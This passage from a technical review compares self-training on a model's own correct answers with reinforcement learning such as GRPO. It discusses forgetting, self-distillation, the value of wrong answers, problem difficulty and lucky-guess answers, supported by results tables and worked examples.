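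SFT on the model's own answers always caused more forgetting than GRPO, and in three of the six rows it caused more than distillation. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model was then less accurate on the new task, even with more passes.

One likely reason theory and practice differ is that the theorem describes the whole distribution of correct answers, while these models were trained on at most five samples from it per prompt, each used twice. Fitting a few texts can move a model far from the distribution that produced them.

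These results also weaken the link between forgetting and KL divergence. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. On MMLU, both models in the table forgot more when they trained on their own answers than when they trained on the larger model's, even though their KL divergence was smaller.

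Some of the measured forgetting is probably a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of skill. After SFT on Countdown, an arithmetic game, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of conversation dropped from 41.6% to exactly 0%, while after RL it was 42.0%. Learning Countdown can hardly have erased every conversational skill, so the model may have started to answer everything as if it were a Countdown problem. But Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT changed models' internal representations more than RL did. When they compared representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means that the arrangement of the representations is unchanged.

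Resampling removed most of the problem. When Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT on the correct ones made the models about as accurate as distillation or better on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. This method, iterated RFT, uses the same SFT procedure as a single round and also discards wrong answers. The result is consistent with ReST-EM, which resampled in every round and caused no major losses. SFT on answers generated during GRPO training produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO itself and slightly more forgetting.

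Chen and colleagues explain RL's advantage by the direction of the KL divergence each method minimises. SFT minimises KL(target || model), so the model has to spread probability over everything in the training data. RL minimises KL(model || target), so the model can concentrate on the good answers closest to what it already produces. They simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, training with the RL objective caused slightly more forgetting than training with the SFT objective. When the model had two curves, the RL objective moved one and left the other almost unchanged, while the SFT objective lost 12% of the overlap with old knowledge. The RL objective also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. The simulation illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove that language models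 behave this way.

### Fresh samples and the new task

The same experiments show that methods that preserve old abilities can differ in how well they teach new ones. Chen and colleagues also trained their larger models with REINFORCE, which with rewards of 1 and 0 is again SFT on fresh correct answers. Training on Countdown with either REINFORCE or GRPO did not reduce the models' accuracy on other tasks. But REINFORCE raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, and Qwen-2.5-7B's by 11.9 points, compared with 29.2.

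Training on fresh samples was therefore enough to protect old abilities here, but it did much worse than GRPO on the new task. The difference might come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, or from the greater weight it gives to problems the model rarely solves. REINFORCE may also have needed more training.

### The model as its own teacher

Combining fresh samples with a richer signal than right or wrong tests their value more directly. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes a rollout and a stronger model, the teacher, assesses every token of it. Lu compares RL to playing chess and learning only who won, ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner never reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

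On-policy self-distillation does without the stronger model. In the version that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced, teacher and student are the same model with different prompts. The student sees only the problem and writes a rollout. The teacher also has a reference solution in its prompt. It writes nothing, but at every position in the student's rollout it produces its own probabilities for the next token. The loss for a rollout of N tokens is:

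loss = (1/N) × sum over positions n of D(teacher's probabilities at n ‖ student's probabilities at n)

D is a measure of difference such as KL divergence, and the update changes only the student. Suppose the student working on the clips problem has written "In May, Natalia sold" and gives "half" a probability of 0.6 and "twice" 0.4 as the next word. The teacher, which is given the solution, assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. With KL divergence, this position adds 0.33 to the sum, and the update moves the student towards "half". A position adds nothing if the student and teacher give the same probabilities there.

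RFT keeps or discards whole answers. If the student wrongly writes "twice" and ends with the wrong total, RFT discards the answer, but if the total is right, it reinforces every token equally, including "twice". Self-distillation can correct that word in either case. STaR's hints shape the answers that the model trains on, whereas in self-distillation the student writes without help and the solution affects only how its answer is assessed.

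On three sets of competition mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues report that self-distillation at least matched GRPO and beat SFT. With Qwen3-1.7B, it scored higher than GRPO after the same number of updates, although its training rollouts were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's to about 16,000. GRPO stalled because, within 100 steps, more than half of its batches contained only groups whose answers all received the same reward, which provide no training signal. Self-distillation had an advantage in this comparison because its teacher was given a full written solution, while GRPO needs only the final answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which puts demonstrations in the teacher's prompt, reports higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and much less forgetting.

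### When self-distillation harms reasoning

Later work found that the method can make a model worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, a form of self-distillation, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. GRPO raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with a full solution in the teacher's prompt lowered it by about 40%.

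Kim and colleagues suggest that a teacher shown the solution expresses little doubt, and that a student trained to imitate it stops looking for its own mistakes. Without help, the model solved 30% of a set of difficult problems and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times per answer. With a full solution in the prompt, it solved 98% and used such words nine times. To test the explanation, they penalised these words during GRPO training. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO, perhaps because the list of words covers only some expressions of doubt.

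One of their experiments is directly relevant to filtered self-training. They fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without a full solution in the prompt. Training on the unaided answers changed accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the aided answers lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. The same model wrote both sets, and a verifier would have passed both. For this purpose, an answer counts as the model's own only if the model wrote it from the prompt it will face later. STaR's hinted answers don't meet this condition, although a hint that contains only the final result reveals much less than a full solution. The aided answers were also about a sixth as long as the unaided ones, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from training the model to write shorter answers.

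The number of training problems also changed the outcome. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned the training set quickly and with much shorter answers than GRPO, but with 512 it fell behind. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which contain different problems, SDPO did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems, and it stayed below the base model even with the full set. Evidently a model can overfit even when all its training samples came from the current model. Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO looked so good in earlier tests because they covered a narrow range of problems. One used chemistry questions of only six types, and another trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems.

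Other results support this. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) also reports that self-distillation degrades models trained for long reasoning when the teacher is given a solution. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that models learning several tasks in turn forget much more with SDPO than with GRPO, so fresh samples do not always protect old abilities. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) kept the loss the same and varied only whether the teacher or the student generated the rollouts. Training converged faster on the teacher's rollouts. When the teacher continues the student's text, it predicts much the same tokens as the student, so the student has less to learn from.

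### Adapting outside solutions to the model

If closeness to the base model is what counts, a developer could rewrite outside solutions until they resemble the model's own. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, do this before ordinary SFT. Their target is the same distribution that RFT samples from, but RFT can't reach it on problems that the model almost never solves. Karan and colleagues start from an expert's solution instead and work as follows:

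1. The base model begins a version of the solution in its own words, with the expert's solution in its prompt.
2. The program cuts this version at a random point, and the model writes a new continuation, again with the expert's solution in view.
3. The program calculates how probable the old and new versions are under the base model without the expert's solution, and keeps the more probable one.
4. It repeats the second and third steps ten times, then extends the text by 32 tokens and starts again.

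An exact version of this algorithm, Metropolis-Hastings, sometimes accepts a less probable text, so the shortcut favours the model's most typical phrasing more than the exact version does. About 94% to 96% of the adapted solutions still had the right answer.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on each new task and the average on tests of older abilities. The mathematics test uses the harder problems from MATH. Two of the averages, 60.3 and 40.2, differ from the paper's figures, which contain small arithmetic errors.

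| Model and new task | Test | Base | SFT on expert solutions | Self-distillation | GRPO | SFT on adapted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chemistry | New task | 34.3 | 61.8 | 61.8 | | 66.0 |
| | Old abilities | 60.3 | 52.0 | 56.8 | | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | New task | 31.5 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 45.7 | 49.5 |
| | Old abilities | 42.2 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
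| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, medicine | New task | 35.3 | 44.8 | 46.6 | | 45.8 |
| | Old abilities | 60.3 | 35.3 | 50.1 | | 51.6 |

SFT on adapted solutions beat GRPO in mathematics, and it beat self-distillation in two of the three tasks. In medicine it scored slightly below self-distillation on the new task and still lost almost nine points on older abilities. Self-distillation also scored higher on chemistry with another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (59.7% to 58.3%). Most of these margins are small for tests of 600 to 1,024 questions. The researchers tuned their SFT runs but used default settings for GRPO, which may have lowered GRPO's scores.

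A larger lead over GRPO on MATH-500, 58.2% against 31.3%, is hard to trust. The model trained with GRPO scored 45.7% on the harder problems, so its much lower score on a set that includes easier ones suggests a problem with its answer format. The 8,230 training problems also outnumber the 7,500 in MATH's training set, so they must include some from MATH's test set, which is where MATH-500 comes from.

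Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on different versions of expert chemistry solutions. It scored 66.0% after training on solutions adapted to Qwen, 61.8% after training on the original solutions, and 57.3% after training on solutions adapted to Olmo. The problems, experts and rewriting procedure were the same for both adapted versions, so it matters which model the text resembles. None of the text came from a model in the middle of training, so the benefit of resembling the model does not require fresh samples.

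Without an RFT baseline, it is unclear how much the expert solutions added. The 3B model would have produced plenty of correct answers to train on, since it already solved nearly a third of the mathematics test problems with one attempt. The expert solutions did add something in chemistry, where training on the adapted solutions kept Olmo ahead of its base model even with a very large number of attempts. Some problems went from no successes to a success rate above 50%, which sharpening alone would not be expected to achieve.

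### How much of RL's advantage this could explain

Fresh samples could account for nearly all of RL's advantage over a single round of RFT in preserving old abilities. In both 2025 studies, SFT on fresh correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO in most tests, and resampling once per pass through the data often sufficed.

Training on fresh correct answers achieves anywhere from a small part to nearly all of reinforcement learning's gain on the new task. RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO, while three-round RFT closed only part of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment. On Countdown, SFT on fresh correct answers achieved 12% of GRPO's gain with one model and 41% with the other. Some of this variation must come from prompt weighting and the amount of training, which none of these experiments held constant.

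An ablation would need to separate the age of the samples from which model generated them. Comparing ordinary RFT with constantly resampled RFT would test the effect of age, and a third version that resamples once per pass would show how fresh the samples need to be.

Researchers could test whether it matters which model wrote the answers. They would take two base models of similar ability, such as Qwen and Olmo, train each on its own fresh answers, and store those answers in order. They would then train a new copy of each model on the other's stored answers. Both sets of answers would improve as training went on, so the only difference would be which model wrote them. If the swapped copies learned the new task as well as the originals, the benefit of on-policy training would come from steadily better answers, regardless of which model wrote them. If the copies learned the task equally well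 but forgot more of their old abilities, the source of the answers would matter only for retaining those abilities.

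## Does it matter that failed attempts are thrown away?

Filtered self-training discards wrong answers even when it resamples at every step, while GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. In most comparisons with fresh samples, using the wrong answers as well adds a few points of accuracy and keeps the model's answers more varied. Training on correct answers alone usually produces most of the gain, and training on wrong answers alone can ruin a model.

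### Pushing answers up or down

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect on variety through logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose a problem has three possible answers. A and B are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and C is wrong, with a probability of 0.6. With the step size of 1 used in the table, a training step that pushes A up raises A's logit by 1 minus A's probability and lowers the other logits by their own probabilities. A step that pushes C down lowers C's logit by 1 minus C's probability and raises the other logits by their own probabilities.

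| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Change in logit when A is pushed up | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| New probability | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Change in logit when C is pushed down | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| New probability | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

Suppose answers A and B are correct and C is wrong. Raising the probability of A makes B less likely, even though B is also correct. Lowering the probability of C makes both A and B more likely, but it would raise B just as much if B were wrong, because a penalty on C contains no information about which of the other answers is right.

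This contrast disappears on average, for the same reason that GRPO's first step has the same direction as RFT's. Training on only the correct answers changes the three logits by an average of +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24, and so does training on only the wrong ones. With unlimited fresh samples and one update per batch, wrong answers would therefore add nothing.

Real training uses few rollouts, and B has a 43% chance of not appearing in eight. If A appears and B doesn't, training on correct answers makes B less likely. B is then more likely to be missing from the next batch too, so its probability can keep falling.

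Wrong answers could also help when a model almost never succeeds, but neither self-training nor GRPO learns from a batch in which every rollout fails. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, this happens in 85% of batches of eight. Xiong and colleagues found that ignoring these batches was GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed study of what wrong answers add to self-training. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems resembling those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions, and fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters on these problems and solutions. They then sampled 100 answers per problem from a fine-tuned model and used up to four correct ones for RFT. RFT was as accurate as SFT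 on twice as many problems with the larger models' solutions.

Training on more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it lowered accuracy. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or mistaken steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. To test this, they inserted such steps into the training solutions without changing the final answers. The resulting model did worse than the one that had generated the solutions.

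To find the harmful steps, they cut a solution after each step and had the model complete it several times. In one of their examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, and 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives $1 for an apple. An incorrect solution adds the two equations, which is valid but unhelpful, and later concludes that a pear costs $5 instead of $7. Suppose 60% of completions succeed after the two equations are set up, 30% after the addition and none after the wrong price. The addition and the wrong price each lower the success rate by 30 percentage points, so each has an advantage of −0.3. Setting up the equations was sound, but GRPO would penalise all three steps equally.

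Setlur and colleagues estimated, at each step of a solution, the chance that at least one of five completions would succeed. They cut each wrong solution at the first step where this chance was lowest and paired it with a correct solution. They trained on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The resulting model performed as well as one trained with SFT on about eight times as many problems. Training on the pairs also raised the accuracy of the model damaged by inserted steps by more than 6%.

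Pairing whole correct answers with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over SFT, so the gain depended on locating the mistake. All the answers came from a fixed model, so fresh sampling cannot explain the gain. But the extra completions provide information that ordinary RFT lacks, and this can also improve training on correct steps. When Setlur and colleagues imitated only steps with a high advantage, accuracy no longer stalled as they added solutions. Part of the eightfold gain may therefore come from judging steps separately rather than from penalising wrong ones.

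The method also works poorly on a model that has already memorised its training answers. On a toy path-finding task, it greatly reduced errors when it started from an early SFT checkpoint, but did not help when it started from an over-trained one. The over-trained model could complete a memorised step successfully, so its completions made the step look sound.

### Training on only one kind of answer

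Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems using either only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. They drew fresh samples throughout training, with eight rollouts per problem. The correct-only version is close to RFT with constant resampling. They also tested a version that used both but multiplied the reward for correct answers by 0.1. The table shows pass@k in per cent.

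| Answers used | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 16 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, weighted | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on correct answers raised pass@1 by 10.9 points on MATH, but the model solved fewer problems than its base model when both had four or more attempts at each. Training on wrong answers nearly matched GRPO at one attempt and did no worse than the base model at 256. On AIME 2025, the differences at 256 attempts amount to only a few problems, since the test has 30 and each is worth 3.3 points.

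The difference was larger for Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in a "thinking" mode. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalising wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Training on correct answers did not improve it. The penalties probably drew out an ability the model already had, which fits the view that these methods mainly improve reliability.

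In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on only correct or only wrong answers affects generalisation. They ran GRPO as usual, but after calculating the advantages they removed either the correct or the wrong answers before each update. Their two starting models had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives scores in per cent, and "Other tests" is the average of AIME 2025, two sets of science questions and a set of Chinese examination questions.

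| Answers used | 1.5B, training problems | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, other tests | 7B, training problems | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 28.8 | 41.3 | 70.4 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Correct only | 59.3 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| Wrong only | 58.1 | 35.0 | 46.1 | 71.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Both | 60.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 | 72.5 | 54.4 | 64.7 |

Mu and colleagues conclude that correct answers help a model fit its training problems and wrong answers help it generalise. The smaller model's results are consistent with this, but one set of science questions accounts for about three quarters of the gap on the other tests between training only on correct answers and training only on wrong ones. On the other science set, every version of the smaller model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so answer formats may have affected the results. Overfitting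 cannot explain why the larger model, when trained on correct answers, did worse than its starting model even on the training problems.

Training on wrong answers alone is also risky. Zhu and colleagues saw accuracy decline after hundreds of updates, though not with the weighted version. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that using both kinds of answer worked best. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on wrong answers alone, it eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens without indicating a good replacement. When they trained it on correct answers alone, it learned to guess the result without reasoning.

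Tang and colleagues also found that training on only correct or only wrong answers damaged the 7B model that Mu and colleagues had used, whereas Mu and colleagues found that wrong answers alone worked about as well as both kinds together. The results may differ because the two studies weighted answers differently. Mu and colleagues kept GRPO's advantages, which give no weight to problems the model always fails, while Tang and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues' procedure, which gives every wrong answer the same penalty.

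### Adding wrong answers to fine-tuning

SFT can also include wrong answers by giving them a negative weight, but the simplest version is unstable. In *RIFT* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues multiply the log-probability of each answer by a reward, +1 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so making a wrong answer even rarer always improves the objective. The gradient on the answer's logit is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the answer's probability, so it stays close to its maximum even when the answer has almost disappeared.

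RIFT keeps the logarithm for correct answers but uses the probability itself, π, for wrong ones. The push away from a wrong answer is then proportional to π(1 − π), which is about 0.01 when π is 0.01, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Sampling fresh answers has the same effect without changing the formula, because a model seldom writes an answer that has become unlikely. The instability therefore mainly affects training on stored answers. A long answer has a probability near zero from the start, so RIFT's penalty can matter only if training applies it token by token.

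Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems from the starting model and compared RIFT with RFT on seven mathematics benchmarks. RIFT's average accuracy was 37.0% against RFT's 25.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 48.7% against 45.8% for the 7B version, and 44.3% against 42.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. However, RFT used five times RIFT's learning rate and different training software. The largest gap is especially doubtful, because RFT brought the same 1.5B model to 35.9% when the problems came from another collection. These results suggest that stored wrong answers can help, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

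*NFT* offers a cleaner comparison, with new samples in every iteration. Its method treats the model's original distribution as a mixture of correct and wrong answers:

original = p × (distribution of correct answers) + (1 − p) × (distribution of wrong answers)

Training aims to make the model match the distribution of correct answers. If the model stands in for that distribution, the implied distribution of wrong answers is (original − p × model) / (1 − p). In the three-answer example, p is 0.4 and the implied probability of C starts at (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.6, or 0.6. Fine-tuning the implied distribution on C raises this probability towards 1, which it reaches only when the model's own probability of C is zero. SFT on wrong answers can therefore make the model less likely to write them.

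The table compares the method with RFT on the same fresh-sampling schedule, with GRPO, and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The figures are average percentage accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT, resampled | Correct only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | Both | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | Both | 49.5 | |
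| DAPO | Both | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones added 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Training on correct answers alone (RFT) still achieved about 80% of NFT's gain for both models. Answers became less varied during training with RFT and more varied with NFT. A very harsh penalty on wrong answers reduced NFT's accuracy, so NFT also needed a limit on that penalty.

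### Evidence that wrong answers add little

RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO while training only on correct answers. The gap between them was smaller than the gap between RFT and NFT, possibly because RAFT++ uses clipping. The RFT baseline in *NFT* probably resembled plain RAFT, which has no clipping.

Answers can also be kept varied without training on wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues raised RAFT++'s limit on how far an update can increase a token's probability from 20% to 28%, so rare tokens could become more likely faster. On the Llama model, answers stayed more varied and the training reward ended higher. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that in PPO and GRPO, penalties mostly counteract the reinforcement of correct answers. If that is their main role, another way of limiting reinforcement might work too.

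Penalising a whole wrong answer also discourages the good reasoning in it. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions with wrong final answers. The model improved greatly and ended only 5% to 10% behind one trained on correct solutions. Hou and colleagues also saw gains from imitating wrong rollouts. These gains are hard to reconcile with treating every token in a wrong answer as a mistake.

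*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured the side effects of penalising wrong answers by applying one GRPO update to one question at a time. On some questions, the penalties left correct answers barely more likely than before, or even less likely. On others, GRPO raised the likelihood of correct answers more than training on correct answers alone did. Which wrong answers a model learns from may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers.

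Discarding wrong answers can also hurt performance. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) found that GRPO sometimes fell below its baseline when it trained models without wrong answers, as they overfitted to problems they could already solve.

### Separating wrong answers from fresh samples

Most comparisons between self-training and reinforcement learning vary both whether wrong answers are used and how old the samples are. Chaudhry's three-round RFT, for instance, differed from GRPO in both. *NFT* and Zhu and colleagues isolate the effect of wrong answers with fresh samples, and Setlur and colleagues show that wrong answers help with stored samples. None of them measured the effects of wrong answers and sample age separately on the same model and problems.

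The four-way comparison of RFT and GRPO, each with stored and fresh samples, would show whether wrong answers help mainly when samples are old. If they do, frequent resampling could replace training on wrong answers. An extra run that trains only on correct answers, with the looser clipping limit, would show how much of the benefit comes from variety alone.

Varying the number of rollouts per problem would test why training on wrong answers helps. When samples come from the current model, correct-only and wrong-only updates are the same on average. With one update per batch, the gap between training with and without wrong answers should therefore shrink as rollouts per problem rise from 8 to 128. If it did, training on wrong answers would mainly be making up for correct answers that the model happened not to sample, and a developer could either penalise failures or generate more samples.

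## Which correct answers enter the training set?

A verifier that compares final answers cannot control how many answers each problem contributes, whether their reasoning is sound, or what other habits they contain. Fine-tuning passes any imbalance between problems, faulty reasoning and other habits on to the model.

### Easy and hard problems

A model trained on its own correct answers learns nothing from problems it never solves. PaLM 2-L, for instance, solved only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems at least once, so about a third contributed nothing. Easy problems are heavily overrepresented among the correct answers, and this imbalance tends to last. Koh and colleagues ranked problems by how often STaR had trained on them. Three rounds later, 72.4% of the problems in the least-used quarter and 91.2% of those in the most-used quarter were still in the same quarter.

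The simplest remedy is to limit how many correct answers are kept per problem. ReST-EM, for example, keeps at most ten. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, ReST-EM averaged 68.7% over six datasets, compared with 63.9% for a version of STaR that kept every correct answer. Both methods restarted from the base model in each round, but ReST-EM also sampled 11 answers per problem instead of two, so the limit may explain only part of the difference.

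AdaSTaR, Koh and colleagues' own method, changes which problems the model attempts. It starts with the problems sampled longest ago and, among those, takes the ones with the lowest success rate at the last attempt. To avoid giving a weak model too many hard problems, it updates its records for only some of the problems it has just sampled, starting with the hardest. The share it updates is the square of the model's training accuracy, so at 50% accuracy it updates a quarter. The others keep their old dates and come up again in the next round, which mixes easier problems back in.

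The table shows average test accuracy in per cent. The second column leaves out causal reasoning, where scores varied widely between methods.

| How the method chooses problems | All six datasets | Without causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| At random (STaR, continuing from the latest model) | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Longest ago, then hardest | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| Longest ago, with easier problems mixed in, ignoring difficulty | 75.9 | 72.4 |
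| AdaSTaR | 77.8 | 74.2 |

AdaSTaR was about two points more accurate than random choice. It also used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate competing method, which may matter more in practice. Balance alone did not help, since the version that put hard problems first spread training at least as evenly as AdaSTaR but was less accurate than random choice. Koh and colleagues suspect that the answers it kept contained worse reasoning. GPT-4o checked samples of the correct answers from four datasets and found flawed reasoning about 9% more often in the hard-first version's answers.

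### Leaving out the hardest problems

In RL, the model also learns nothing from problems it always fails. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that this is an advantage. Using models that take both images and text, they sampled eight answers to each training example and called the example easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. In effect, GRPO trains only on the medium examples, while SFT on reference answers trains on all of them.

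To test whether difficulty matters, they fine-tuned models on equal numbers of easy, medium or hard examples. One task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The OOD tests used artistic renditions of objects and photographs that image classifiers tend to misclassify. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training examples | New ImageNet photographs | Artistic renditions | Difficult photographs |
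|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a short initial fine-tuning | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Hard examples improved accuracy on the original task as much as medium ones did, but greatly reduced it on the other two tests. Even when hard examples made up only 5% of the training set, accuracy on artistic renditions was 3.7 points lower than without them. Hard examples also produced much larger gradients, as one would expect when SFT raises the probability of answers that the model almost never gives.

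Lu and colleagues then compared full training runs on four OOD tests, two of them about locating objects in images. The 7B model averaged 57.6% after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO and 60.4% after SFT on medium examples only. SFT on easy and medium examples did best, at 61.1%. (The paper reports 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) Leaving out hard examples lowered accuracy on new ImageNet photographs from 93.7% after ordinary SFT to 91.4%, while GRPO scored 90.8%.

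Filtered self-training already leaves out hard examples in this sense, because it has no correct answers to them. If the choice of examples fully explained RL's advantage, RFT should generalise about as well as GRPO. One of Lu and colleagues' experiments supports this. On six mostly mathematical image-reasoning benchmarks, models trained on their own correct answers averaged 47.6% and 53.2%, against 48.1% and 53.1% for GRPO. But Chaudhry found a large gap between RFT and GRPO on text problems, and restricting RFT to problems of medium difficulty did not close it. Lu and colleagues' result is better evidence about SFT on outside answers, where the hard examples harm generalisation, than about self-training.

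### A theory of automatic curricula

A developer can also use the model's mistakes to choose which problems to sample solutions for. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that this can greatly reduce the computation needed for training, under a coverage assumption. For every problem, the starting model must have a probability of at least 1/C of writing the solution a perfect model would write. If C is 100, it succeeds in at least one attempt in a hundred on average.

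Their baseline is close to RFT. It samples about C answers to each problem, keeps those with a correct result, discards very improbable ones and fits a new model to the rest. To bring the error rate on new problems of the same kind down to ε, it needs about d/ε problems, and therefore about dC/ε samples, where d measures how complex the family of possible models is. An automatic curriculum reduces the number of samples to about dC + d/ε. If d is 1,000, C is 100 and ε is 0.01, the curriculum needs 200,000 samples instead of ten million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

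The saving comes from sampling heavily only where it is needed:

1. The method samples about C answers per problem on a small set and trains a first model, which needs to be right only about three-quarters of the time.
2. The trained model tries further problems, and the verifier checks its answers. This takes few samples per problem because the trained model no longer needs C attempts.
3. The method selects problems with an emphasis on those the model got wrong, goes back to the starting model for about C answers to each, and trains another model on the correct ones.
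4. It repeats the second and third steps, and all the trained models vote on the final answer. The voting error shrinks by a constant factor with each few models added, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

The baseline result guarantees accuracy on problems outside the training set, which the proof by Chang and colleagues does not, and the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training problems. This is consistent with self-training generalising when there are enough problems. But the baseline result assumes that each problem has a single right answer, that the models are deterministic, and that some model in the family solves every problem. A more general version allows the coverage assumption to fail on a small share of problems. Neither version helps when the model has no realistic chance of solving a third of the training problems.

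### Right answers from bad reasoning

One solution to the earlier clips problem swapped the months and still reached 72. Correct answers with faulty reasoning are more common when guessing works. Zelikman and colleagues point out that simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, are right about 30% of the time on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions. In one kind of bad reasoning that STaR accepted, the model writes that the answer must have a certain property, then picks an option as correct because it has that property, without giving any reason to believe that it does.

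Suppose a model reasons soundly in a fraction s of its attempts and always answers those correctly. In the rest it guesses, and each guess is correct with probability g. An attempt then passes the verifier with probability s + (1 − s)g, and the share of accepted answers that are lucky guesses is (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g). The table gives this share as a percentage.

| Attempts with sound reasoning | Five options, random guess (g = 0.2) | Five options, simple rule (g = 0.3) | Yes or no (g = 0.5) |
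|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 55 | 67 |
| 50% | 17 | 23 | 33 |
| 80% | 5 | 7 | 11 |

The first row is close to STaR's starting point. Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and a model that reasons soundly on 20% of questions and guesses on the rest would get 36% right. If GPT-J worked this way, more than two-fifths of the first training set would have been lucky guesses. By the end of training, accuracy had reached 72.5%, and the same calculation puts the share of lucky guesses at about 9%.

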